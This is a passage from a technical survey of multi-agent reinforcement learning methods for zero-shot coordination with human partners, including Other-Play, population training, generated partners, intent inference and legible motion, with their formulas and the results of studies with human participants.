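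### Other-Play: scrambling the labels

Hu's remedy for the lever problem is to make arbitrary conventions useless during training. It starts from the game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling states and actions that leave the game unchanged. Swapping two of the 1-point levers is one. In Hanabi, swapping red and blue throughout is another. If $\Phi$ is the set of such relabellings and $\phi(\pi)$ is the policy $\pi$ with its labels changed by $\phi$, Other-Play looks for

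$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[S(\pi,\phi(\pi))\big]$$

The training program draws a random relabelling for each player at the start of every game. One player's red may be the other's blue, so a private code based on red stops working. In the lever game, two players who each choose a 1-point lever now match only one time in nine, even in training. The 0.9 lever is unaffected, so the agent learns to choose it. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) reaches the same choice by building the symmetry into the network.

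In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method. Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 out of 25, while the self-play score barely fell, from 23.97 to 23.93. They then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points earned before a third mistake, which loses the game. They made a third mistake in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Players in a later experiment, however, disliked having an Other-Play agent as a partner.

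The self-play agent in this test had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random start. Doing well with agents trained the same way is not enough for doing well with people.

Other-Play also requires the designer to supply the symmetries, and an irregular kitchen may have none, even though its chefs still need to agree on who uses which pot. More than one best policy can also remain after the symmetries are removed. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example in which two players choose between two levers twice and see each other's first choice before making the second. If they match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Other-Play rates these policies equally, but an agent that repeats will never match one that switches.

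The theory also assumes that the partner reasons the same way. Hu's levers have no labels or positions, but real levers do, and people use these cues to coordinate. For example, a person facing a row of ten levers might take the first.

### A population of partners

Instead of preventing conventions, a designer can expose the agent to many of them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, did this with *fictitious co-play*, which has two stages:

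1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. Save a copy of each before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end.
2. Freeze these 96 copies and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

If $\mathcal{P}$ is the pool of partners, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_p\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[S(\pi_c,\pi_p)\big]$$

Partners trained separately develop different conventions, and including early copies of them adds different skill levels. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to do all the adapting.

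The unskilled partners were essential. When the pool contained only fully trained agents, average deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human proxy and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents from self-play, from a population trained together, or from training with a human model (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred the co-play agent as a partner. However, the human model in this comparison was trained on half of a set of only five games per kitchen, far less data than Carroll's.

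Every partner in such a pool tries to maximise the score, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who prefers to cook tomato soup. The fictitious co-play agent ignores this and adds onions, producing a mixed soup that is worth nothing.

A pool can also contain many agents that play much alike. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), looks for partners that score badly with one another, with a safeguard against partners that sabotage the game. In a test with 25 people in Coordination Ring, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The participants followed several conventions, so an agent that had learned one typical human style would not have suited them all.

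### Generating new partners

Any fixed pool leaves gaps between its members. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, filled them with a model that can produce new partners on demand. Their method, GAMMA, works as follows:

1. Collect recorded games, either from people or from a pool of simulated agents.
2. Train a pair of networks on them. An encoder $q$ compresses a game $\tau$ into a list of 16 numbers, $z$, that captures how the player played. A decoder $p$ predicts the player's next action from $z$ and the game so far.
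3. For each new training game, draw a random $z$ and let the decoder play as the partner, $\mu_z$.

The networks in step 2, together called a variational autoencoder, train to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t\mid z,\tau_{<t})\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the player's actions. The second, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the values of $z$ close to a standard bell curve, so that a random draw from that curve gives a plausible player. The agent's own objective is then

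$$\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[S(\pi_c,\mu_z)\big]$$

If a few human games are available, the designer can centre the draws on the human players' average $z$, which Liang and colleagues call human-adaptive sampling. This makes the partners more like people with less human data than training a model from scratch would need.

They tested nine agents with 80 people in two difficult kitchens, Counter Circuit and a variant with both onion and tomato soups. The table gives average scores for seven of the agents. "Varied pool" is a version of fictitious co-play that rewards the partners for behaving differently.

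| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Two-soup kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play pool | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Generated from that pool | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Varied pool | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generated from that pool | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Cloned human | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generated from human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generated from varied pool and human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Generating partners roughly doubled the score of plain fictitious co-play but made no reliable difference to the varied pool's score in Counter Circuit (p = 0.64). The method in the last row scored best in both kitchens, but in the two-soup kitchen its lead over the simple cloned human could easily be chance (p = 0.43). Liang and colleagues report improvements of 60% and 43% over the most competitive earlier methods, but by their scores, the leads over the best earlier method in each kitchen are about 20% and 9%.

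The cloned human beat fictitious co-play in both kitchens, reversing Strouse's result. One likely reason is that each group tested a weaker version of the other's preferred method. Strouse's human model was trained on very little data, and Liang's fictitious co-play pool came from eight self-play agents instead of 32. Together, the two studies do not show that human data is unnecessary.

A generator also reproduces the gaps in the pool of agents it is based on. No agent in CoMeDi's pool cooked with tomatoes in the two-soup kitchen, so the partners generated from that pool didn't either, and the resulting agent scored only 34.7 with people.

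### Varying the kitchen

Six years after Carroll and colleagues proposed training one agent on arbitrary kitchens, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, did so. Their method, CEC, uses ordinary self-play but changes the kitchen, $m$, from game to game:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M}}\big[S(\pi,\pi;m)\big]$$

A generator takes the walls of a standard kitchen, moves the pots, ingredients, plates and serving points, rotates the result and ensures that the chefs can still make soup. It can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens. Because the kitchen keeps changing, the agent cannot rely on a memorised route and has to learn habits that apply more widely. These habits may work better with a stranger.

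Jha and colleagues first tested cross-environment cooperation (CEC) in a small game in which two agents must stand on different green squares. Self-play agents failed with new partners. Fictitious co-play did better on the layout it had trained on but failed when the squares moved slightly. CEC scored 0.931 with new partners on a layout it had not trained on, close to the 0.955 of a perfect partner. In Overcooked with people, CEC outscored population-trained agents, and participants rated it the best partner of all the methods.

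Agents trained in varied environments can still develop private conventions. Suppose the ten levers were in a new order each game, and both players saw the same order. One agent might learn to take the leftmost 1-point lever and another the rightmost, so they would usually fail to match. Other-Play avoids this by relabeling the game differently for each player.

Zhang and colleagues found this weakness in a foraging game where two agents must meet at one of two goals. CEC agents handled new goal positions well but did worse with unfamiliar partners. Groups of CEC agents also disagreed about what to do in Overcooked. When a chef holding an onion stood just below a pot in Counter Circuit, some agents preferred to walk left, and others preferred to turn to the pot and use it.

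To address this, Zhang and colleagues developed a method that varies both partners and surroundings, Cross-Environment Co-Play, or CECP. It first trains self-play agents across many generated kitchens and keeps early, middle and late copies of six of them. A new agent then trains with these frozen partners, again across many kitchens:

$$\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M},\,\pi_p\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[S(\pi_c,\pi_p;m)\big]-\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$$

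The last term is a penalty for failing to predict the next state of the kitchen:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the network's internal summary of the game so far, $a_t$ is the agent's own action, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The next state depends on both what the partner does and how the kitchen works, so the network can predict it well only if $z_t$ contains information about both. Jha and colleagues had also tried combining the two kinds of variety, without good results. Removing the prediction task from CECP clearly lowered its cross-play scores.

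In the foraging game, CECP scored about twice as much as CEC when both the partner and the goal positions were new. Zhang and colleagues then recruited 73 people, assigned each to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, and had them play one game with each of six agents. Teams with CECP scored significantly higher than those with any other agent, even though CECP had never trained in either kitchen and four of its five rivals had trained in the one where they were tested. Participants also rated CECP more adaptable and less frustrating.

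More variety among partners does not fully explain it. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the agents in each pool acted in the same situations, on a scale where 0 means they acted identically. CECP's pool scored 0.299, about the same as fictitious co-play's 0.309 and well below CoMeDi's 0.429.

### State blocking

Generating kitchens requires a simulator that the designer can rearrange. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, produce varied partners without changing the kitchen. They choose certain states at random, such as a chef standing in a particular spot, and reduce a partner's reward when it comes near them:

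$$\tilde{R}=R-\alpha\sum_{\tilde{s}\in\tilde{\mathcal{S}}}\frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1}-\tilde{s}\rVert+\epsilon}$$

$R$ is the usual reward, $\tilde{\mathcal{S}}$ is the set of blocked states, $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A partner penalized for taking the shortest route learns to take a longer one, so it still delivers soup, but less efficiently.

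Blocking an essential state, such as the one where a chef picks up a plate, would produce a useless partner, so as training goes on, the program becomes less likely to block states when doing so greatly lowers the expected score. The agent trains for the normal reward. In each game, its partner is equally likely to be a copy of itself or a partner with blocked states, and the agent is not told which states are blocked.

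Kang and colleagues trained each method ten times and paired the resulting agents with copies of themselves and with one another.

| Method | Counter Circuit, own copy | Counter Circuit, new partner | Coordination Ring, own copy | Coordination Ring, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 | 32 | 287 | 41 |
| Fictitious co-play | 103 | 107 | 159 | 166 |
| GAMMA | 66 | 74 | 143 | 142 |
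| CEC | 82 | 52 | 203 | 175 |
| State blocking | 246 | 168 | 333 | 316 |

The self-play row shows the lever problem in a kitchen, where agents lose about 80% or more of their score with a new partner. The drop is larger in a game where four agents must each reach a different goal and can divide the goals in 24 ways. With new partners, self-play fell from 990 points to 77, while fictitious co-play scored 236 and state blocking scored 957.

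In a trial with 40 people, state blocking achieved the highest scores in all five standard kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth coordination. It needed 30 million training steps, while CEC needed 3 billion. However, Kang and colleagues tuned the method's settings for each environment, and an agent trained this way has practised in only one kitchen. They did not compare state blocking with CECP, so it is unclear which would do better with people.

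### What human proxies miss

Each of these methods did best in the main comparison run by its own inventors, and most of those comparisons began with tests using a human proxy. The agent that does best with a proxy often also does best with people, as it did in the experiments of Strouse and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues. Proxy tests are less reliable for judging how large an advantage is or which of two close competitors is better.

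One reason is that people, unlike proxies, learn as they play. In the layout Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents always carried soup out by the same path, even when a person was standing in it. People learned to keep the path clear, which a proxy would never do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why their proposed agent's advantage over the self-play agents was smaller with people than in simulation, since an agent that doesn't adapt benefits most from a partner who does. In Liang and colleagues' trial, people's scores rose as they played more games, and about half of them described themselves as new to Overcooked. Long experiments may therefore understate how badly a first encounter goes.

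A proxy can also favour agents that trained with a similar model. A cloned human has quirks, such as getting stuck against a wall, and an agent can learn to exploit them without becoming a better partner for people, so Liang and colleagues did not use proxy scores to judge agents trained on human data. In Counter Circuit, their human-adaptive agent ended up no better than the agent trained with a cloned human when both played with a held-out proxy, but with people it scored 91.1 to the other agent's 53.5.

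Proxies also usually learn from very little data. Zhang's test proxies learned from three to five recorded games per kitchen. Each proxy blends several people into a single style, although real players follow different conventions.

Finally, tests with a proxy can't measure whether people like working with an agent. The team's score can also hide a bad agent, because a person can make up for it by doing most of the cooking. In the trial by Strouse and colleagues, people clearly preferred the human-model agent to the agent from a population trained together (p = 0.003), although teams with either agent delivered about the same number of soups.

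### When hand-written rules are enough

None of the trials by Strouse, Liang, Zhang or Kang included a partner with hand-written rules, so they cannot show that learning was necessary. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, November 2026) made that comparison by pairing students with an agent in a first-person cattle-herding game. The cattle stand still until a herder comes within 10 metres and then move away, so the herders must get behind them to drive them into a circle in the middle of the field.

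All the agents used the same model of human movement and differed only in how they chose the next animal:

- The rule-based agent followed rules drawn from observing people. It went for the animal at the smallest angle from its own position, as seen from the circle, and if two were nearly in line it collected the farther one first. An extra rule favoured animals far from the other herder.
- The self-play agent learned with other learning agents.
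- The "human-sensitive" agent learned with the rule-based agent as its partner.

The analysis covered 62 participants, each paired with one kind of agent, over 18 rounds with three to five animals. The researchers compared every player's choices and paths with those of people who had played the same rounds together. The rule-based agent behaved most like people, and the self-play agent least. On path similarity, scored from 0 to 1, the rule-based agent was 0.069 higher than the human-sensitive agent and 0.118 higher than the self-play agent.

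Participants' own behaviour differed little between agents. Their paths did not differ significantly, and their choices of animal differed only in rounds with five animals, where people with the rule-based agent made more typical choices than people with the human-sensitive one. Even in those rounds, the choices of participants with the rule-based agent did not differ detectably from those of participants with the self-play agent.

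The rule-based agent had an advantage because the researchers based its rules on how people played the game, then scored it on how closely it resembled people. The study does not report whether teams with the rule-based agent finished faster. With about 20 people per group, the study could also have missed small effects on the participants. Its best evidence for learned agents is that training with a human-like partner produced a more human-like agent than self-play did, as one would expect from Carroll's argument.

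A similar comparison is possible in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues note that an earlier agent, written by hand to play well with people, averaged about 15 points with them, while their own learned agent, Other-Play, averaged 15.75. The two figures come from different experiments, but they don't suggest a large gain from learning.

Hand-written rules are a reasonable choice when the agent has few options at a time, most people handle the task in the same way, and someone can work out what that way is. In an earlier herding study with one herder and three animals, the rules predicted the order people chose in about 79% of rounds. The designer can also read the rules, and the partner can learn them. Rules become less practical as the number of situations grows. Finding them takes a lot of observation, and they may fail in a layout or with a convention the designer did not foresee. Bin Kamruddin and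 colleagues are now testing their rules with up to 12 animals and three herders.

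## Inferring what a person intends and adapting to it

An agent can cope with unfamiliar partners either by playing in a way that works tolerably with all of them or by inferring what kind of partner it has and adapting. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) illustrates the difference with a small game. One player chooses left or right, and the other chooses left, right or a safe option. The pair scores 2 if they pick the same side, 0 if they pick opposite sides, and 1 if the second player plays safe.

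Suppose the agent has the safe option and its partner always picks the same side, but the agent does not know which. An agent that plays safe every time is *robust* and earns 10 points in ten rounds with any such partner. An agent that plays safe once, sees which side the partner chose and matches it from then on is *adaptive* and earns 19 points in the same ten rounds.

A robust policy can choose its action from the current state alone, $\pi(a\mid s)$, but an adaptive policy also needs the history of play, $\pi(a\mid s,h)$. Training with a varied population gives an agent a reason to adapt but doesn't ensure that it will. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) point out in *NestRL* that the agent may learn a "conformant" policy, which does reasonably well across partners without telling them apart, or may ignore its partner altogether. Giving the network a memory doesn't ensure adaptation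 either, because the agent may not learn to use it.

### A test for adaptation

An experimenter can tell the two kinds of policy apart as follows:

1. Freeze the agent's weights. Choose two partner programs, A and B, that call for different responses and do not learn.
2. Let one copy of the agent play several games with A and another copy play several with B. Then put both copies in the same state and compare the probabilities they give to each action. If these never differ, the agent is at most robust.
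3. Let the copy that has played with A continue with B, keeping its memory. If it does as well from the start as the copy that already knows B, its behaviour depends on its partner but not in a way that helps.

An easier way to test adaptation is to switch the agent's partner without warning in the middle of a session. If the agent adapts, its score should drop after the switch and then recover. The partners have to be programs because people learn as they play, which can also raise the score.

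### One update, worked through

An adaptive agent can keep a *belief*, which is a list of probabilities, one for each goal the person might have. Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, update it after each of the person's moves:

$$p_{k+1}(j)\;\propto\;p_k(j)\sum_{a}P(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a)\,\pi_H(a\mid s_k,j)$$

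Here $p_k(j)$ is the probability at step $k$ that the person is heading for goal $j$, and $s_k$ is the person's position. $\pi_H$ is a model of how people act when they have that goal, and $P$ is the chance that action $a$ takes them to the new position. The formula sums over actions because the agent sees where the person went but not which key they pressed. The sign $\propto$ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

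In Lin's model, a person chooses among four possible moves. They make the best move toward their goal with probability $q+(1-q)/4$ and each of the others with probability $(1-q)/4$. With $q=0.9$, these probabilities are 0.925 and 0.025.

Suppose a chef is equally likely to be going for onions, a plate or the serving counter, and moves always succeed. The chef then steps left, which is the best move toward both the onions and the plates but not toward the counter.

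| Goal | Belief before | Probability of stepping left | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onions | 0.333 | 0.925 | 0.308 | 0.493 |
| Plates | 0.333 | 0.925 | 0.308 | 0.493 |
| Counter | 0.333 | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.013 |

The step almost rules out the counter but does not distinguish between the other two. If the chef next steps up, which is the best move only for reaching the onions, the estimated probability that the chef is heading for the onions rises to 0.97.

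The inference depends on an accurate model of the person. If the chef stepped up to let the agent pass, the agent now assigns a high probability to the wrong intention. Setting $q$ to 0.6, which assumes a more erratic person, lowers the final figure to 0.86.

Lin and colleagues trained a deep Q-learning agent that takes as input its belief about the person's intention, both players' positions and a list of finished tasks. It worked with a simulated person in a 64-square maze containing nine tasks. The average reward was 775.21 when the agent inferred the person's intention, 776.07 when it was told the intention, and 773.42 when its belief stayed uniform, so inference added less than two points. A simpler method, which treats the most likely goal as certain, scored 768.74 even when it was told the person's actual goal. Learning to plan under uncertainty therefore raised the reward more than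 reducing the uncertainty did.

Much of this is due to the maze's design. Either player could do any task, each task was worth 100 points, and a wasted step lost only 2, so a wrong guess lowered the score only slightly. The simulated people also came from the same family of models that the agent used for inference, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong.

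### Recognising a strategy

People differ in their habits as well as their immediate goals. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, an agent designed to recognise these habits. Like GAMMA, it first compresses recorded games into short lists of numbers. A clustering program then sorts the lists into groups, each representing a strategy. The agent trains with partners generated from one group at a time and receives the group's identity as an input.

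With a new partner, nobody can tell it the group. Each group's model predicts the partner's next action, and the agent shifts weight toward the groups that predict well:

$$\tilde w_c\propto w_c\,p(a\mid c)^{\eta},\qquad w_c\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $w_c$ is the weight on strategy $c$, $p(a\mid c)$ is the probability of the partner's actual move under strategy $c$, and $K$ is the number of strategies. When the learning rate $\eta$ is 1, the left half is the same Bayesian update as in the kitchen example.

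The right half, known as *fixed share*, keeps every strategy's weight from falling below $\alpha/K$. This matters when people change their approach. Without it, a belief built up over 100 consistent moves would take about 100 contrary moves to undo, using the kitchen example's probabilities. With three strategies and $\alpha=0.05$, fixed share reduces that to two.

Li and colleagues tested partner switching by replacing the partner halfway through a game. A version of TALENTS without fixed share failed to update its belief and earned less in the second half. With other simulated partners, TALENTS scored highest in three of four kitchens. In the fourth, Forced Coordination, where the layout already divides the duties, a plain population-trained agent beat it.

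Li and colleagues recruited 119 people for a trial in which each played four minutes with TALENTS, GAMMA and the population-trained agent in one of three kitchens. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents (p < .05). Participants also rated TALENTS higher for fluency and trust than the population-trained agent, but not significantly higher than GAMMA. Li and colleagues excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks, and their statistics imply that about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings. The trial did not include the version without fixed share, so it did not measure how much of the advantage with people came from adapting during the game. TALENTS can recognise only strategies that resemble those in its training data.

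### Adapting without an explicit belief

The agent in *CooT* is a transformer, the type of network used in large language models, and has no list of goals or strategies. Its input is the current state and a record of the last five games. It was trained on data from 36 pairs of agents, in which one agent had a hidden preference, such as avoiding dishes, and the other had learned to respond to it as well as possible. The transformer learned to predict the second agent's actions from the record of play. When it meets a new partner, its weights stay fixed and only the record changes.

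With unfamiliar simulated partners, CooT's scores rose over roughly the first 15 games and then held steady. After a sudden change of partner, it took an average of 3.67 games to recover, with a range of one to six. That is much slower than TALENTS, which is built to adjust within a game. CooT's performance fell when its record of past games grew beyond five, probably because the older games no longer reflected what the partner was doing.

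Thirty-six people played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. They averaged 63.5 points with CooT and 53.0 with the next best agent, which was trained with a varied population. Half of them chose CooT as the best partner. But the scores varied a good deal, and people rated CooT's adaptivity at 3.1, barely above the 2.9 they gave that agent. Nine of the 144 written comments described CooT as adapting.

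### When the partner is out of sight

All these agents can see what their partner is doing. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) limits each player's view to a 7 × 7 window in a burrito-making game, so the partner is often out of sight. Its agent, PIP, keeps one belief about where the partner is and another about what the partner will do next. The second belief separates immediate reactions from longer-term habits. During training, the partner's recorded positions and actions serve as the correct answers for these predictions, but during play the agent has only its own view.

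To check whether the agent used its beliefs about its partner, Yang and colleagues changed only the belief signal, setting it to zero. The agent's choices changed little when the partner was in view, more once the partner had left, and less again after a long absence, when the belief was no longer very useful. Removing the signal reduced reward the most with partners who were out of sight most often. This is good evidence that the policy depends on its partner model and benefits from it.

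The quality of the training partners also mattered. In the most open kitchen, adding both beliefs to a GAMMA agent raised its reward from 163 to 183. The gain was larger, from 182 to 249, for an agent whose simulated partners came from a better generator, which had learned from both players' views. In a trial with 66 people, teams scored highest with PIP, and participants ranked it first more often than GAMMA or a related method. The trial compared complete agents, so it did not test the beliefs separately.

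### When both sides adapt

A person also tries to predict what the agent will do. Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step to the same side, then both step to the other. Players can get stuck in a similar way in the game with left and right. If each copies the other's last choice and they start on opposite sides, they swap sides every round and score nothing, although copying would work with a partner who always chose the same side.

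Drift is a slower process that starts when the agent treats the person's current habit as fixed and adjusts to it. The person notices and adjusts in turn, and the agent takes the new behaviour for the person's preference. Biswas and colleagues note that, where several conventions are possible, a pair may keep adjusting in this way without settling on one.

A person and a machine can learn a task together. In an early experiment, reported in *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm held a tray with a ball, two barriers and a hole. The person controlled the tray's tilt along one axis and a learning agent controlled the other, so neither could get the ball into the hole alone. Each attempt lasted up to 40 seconds, and the agent updated its network between attempts.

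Seven people each practised for 80 attempts, starting with an agent that had trained with an expert for about 15 minutes. Some pairs were succeeding consistently in under an hour. At the end, three people did well with their own agent, two did moderately and two did badly. With an agent that someone else had trained, the three weakest players did better and the three strongest did worse. In general, people played better with agents that behaved more like their own.

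This suggests that the pairs had developed their own ways of playing, and that some had settled on poor ones. No group practised with an agent that had stopped learning, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the people.

Later work on the game tried to address the effort this kind of training takes. Koutrintzes, Spatharis and Dagioglou (2024), in *Human-Aware Design for Transferring Knowledge During Human-AI Co-Learning*, built a virtual version and studied how to train an agent with an expert before giving it to a novice. A person had to play the game to test each new training setting, and a key setting borrowed from other tasks did not work. They also argue that the best-performing agent may not be the best one to give a novice, who may need room to develop a different style. Their two players had each spent at least 100 hours on the game, so the study does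 not show whether novices benefit.

### Why no method can always succeed

Loftin and Oliehoek proved that no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every adaptive partner, which is consistent with the uneven results in the maze.

In a variant of the left-right game, the partner has the safe option. The partner opens with left or right, then plays safe forever if the agent fails to match. The agent cannot know the opening move, so it can do no better than guess at random. It has a 50% chance of guessing correctly and earning 2 points a round; otherwise, it earns 1 point a round after the first. Its expected long-run average is 1.5 points a round, whereas an agent that knew the partner's opening would earn 2. Learning doesn't help, because nothing the agent could learn after a wrong guess would change the partner's behaviour.

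Loftin and Oliehoek showed that cooperation can also fail with partners who always forgive. Suppose the partner expects the agent to play left for $n$ rounds and then switch. The partner plays safe for $n+1$ rounds and moves to left only if the agent has not switched. During those rounds the agent sees only safe play, so it cannot tell whether to persist or try the other side. However patient the agent is, some partner requires more patience. Cooperation becomes learnable if the partner's memory covers only a fixed number of rounds, but Loftin and Oliehoek consider that assumption too restrictive.

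The proof concerns the worst case and doesn't show how common such partners are. But a milder version of the unforgiving partner is easy to imagine, such as someone who collides with the agent twice and then does all the cooking alone. A designer therefore has to assume something about how people adapt.

### Training in levels

NestRL assumes that people reason about their partner only to a limited depth. Biswas and colleagues tested it in a kitchen with three recipes. Each recipe needs an ingredient from both players, so the players must choose the same one, and they can't discuss it. Training has three levels:

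- Level 0 consists of hand-written policies that do not respond to their partner.
- Level 1 agents learn with these as partners, and so learn to adapt to them.
- The level 2 agent learns with a set of frozen level 1 agents. Their weights no longer change, but they still respond to what happens in the game.

Level 1 agents waited to see which recipe their partner was making, and committed second in 85.5% of games. The level 2 agent, whose partners tended to wait, learned to commit first and did so in 79.6% of games. Having one player lead and the other follow avoids the corridor problem.

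Biswas and colleagues applied nested training to six network designs and tested them with new level 1 partners. Success rates were 35–63% with each design's original training and 68–92% with nested training. Three of the rival designs then did slightly better than NestRL's own, so the benefit comes from the training levels rather than the network design. Agents that learned simultaneously succeeded in 100% of games with their training partners and 18.75% with new ones. The new level 1 partners came from the same procedure as the training partners, which favours nested training.

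The paper also has a theorem about *signalling conventions*, which rely on arbitrary codes unrelated to the task. The theorem states that no agent at any level will learn one, provided that:

1. the level 0 policies contain no such codes;
2. each later agent reaches the highest possible average score with the level below, which has at least two policies, and a single policy exists that is an ideal partner for all of them;
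3. the lower level stays frozen while the next one learns.

If one policy can be ideal with every partner, then any policy with the highest average across partners must also be ideal with each of them. A private code works only with a partner who shares it, and the level 0 partners use none, so the level 1 agent cannot depend on one. The same proof then applies at each higher level.

A designer can keep arbitrary signals out of the hand-written policies, but people bring their own. A player might wiggle from side to side to mean "after you", and an agent that encountered no such signals in training may not respond.

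The assumption about ideal partners is the least realistic. An agent needs time to find out whom it is working with, so unless the delay doesn't hurt performance, it cannot do as well with each partner as an agent that knew from the start. People make this harder because one may insist on leading and another on following. Training also fell short of the maximum, as NestRL succeeded in 82% of games with new partners.

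Freezing a partner is easy in training but impossible with people, who keep learning. Someone who notices that the agent always leads may stop watching it, or may start leading too, so that both players go first. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model people who reason at higher levels, and that people may not reason in levels at all. The theorem therefore rules out one kind of failure in training but does not guarantee good performance with people.

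A trial with 25 participants compared NestRL with PACE, an earlier agent that adapts by identifying which of its training partners a new partner resembles. Each participant played two rounds of five games with each agent. Teams completed 79.6% of deliveries with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). Participants felt less time pressure with NestRL and rated it more adaptive (4.42 against 2.56). They also rated it more proactive, but that difference was not statistically significant.

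The success rate with NestRL also rose during each round, while the rate with PACE stayed flat (p = .008 for the difference). Biswas and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent adapting to the person, but it could equally come from people learning to follow an agent that goes first. The level 1 agents behaved this way, taking up that agent's recipe in 84% of the games it led. Following the agent works well when every recipe is worth the same. If the person had wanted a particular dish, an agent that got them to go along by choosing first could have scored just as highly while making the wrong one.

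## Showing the person what the agent is about to do

Even when an agent can infer what its partner intends, the partner still has to work out what the agent intends, and a trained network outputs only its next button press. Four things can help, but researchers often don't distinguish between them.

| | What the person gets | Example: a chef agent heading for the onions |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Movement from which an observer can quickly infer the goal | It veers away from the plates early |
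| Predictability | Movement that matches what an observer who knows the goal expects | It takes the shortest path |
| Announced intent | A separate signal about what the agent will do | "I'm getting an onion" |
| Explanation | The reason for the choice | "The pot needs one more onion" |

Many papers also use the word "explanations" for announcements. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes a model that distinguishes the two. The model has three levels of transparency: the agent's plan, the logic behind it, and the outcomes the agent predicts.

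### Legible and predictable motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) bases legibility and predictability on inferences that run in opposite directions. Legible motion lets an observer infer the robot's goal from its movement. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

Both definitions use a cost $C[\xi]$ for each path $\xi$, such as its length. The cost represents what the observer expects an efficient robot to minimise. The predictability score is

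$$\text{Predictability}(\xi)=\exp(-C[\xi])$$

so the cheapest path is the most predictable. For legibility, suppose the observer has watched the robot move from its start $S$ to a point $Q$. The probability of each goal $G$ is then

$$P(G\mid\xi_{S\to Q})\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}]-V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

Here $V_G(Q)$ is the cost of the cheapest path from $Q$ to $G$, and $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The fraction compares reaching $G$ by way of the movement so far with reaching it by the cheapest route. If the movement would be a detour on the way to $G$, then $G$ becomes less likely. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, $G^*$, over the whole movement:

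$$\text{Legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int P(G^*\mid\xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ is larger at earlier moments. One choice is $T-t$, where $T$ is the duration. Robotics researchers still use this score, for example in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025).

The two scores conflict when possible goals are close together. Suppose two cups stand at (−2, 6) and (2, 6), and a robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and reaches for the cup on the right. The cost function is path length. The straight path is 6.32 units long, and a bent path that goes diagonally to (2, 2) and then straight up is 6.83. The table gives the probability that the observer assigns to the correct cup.

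| Height of the hand | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

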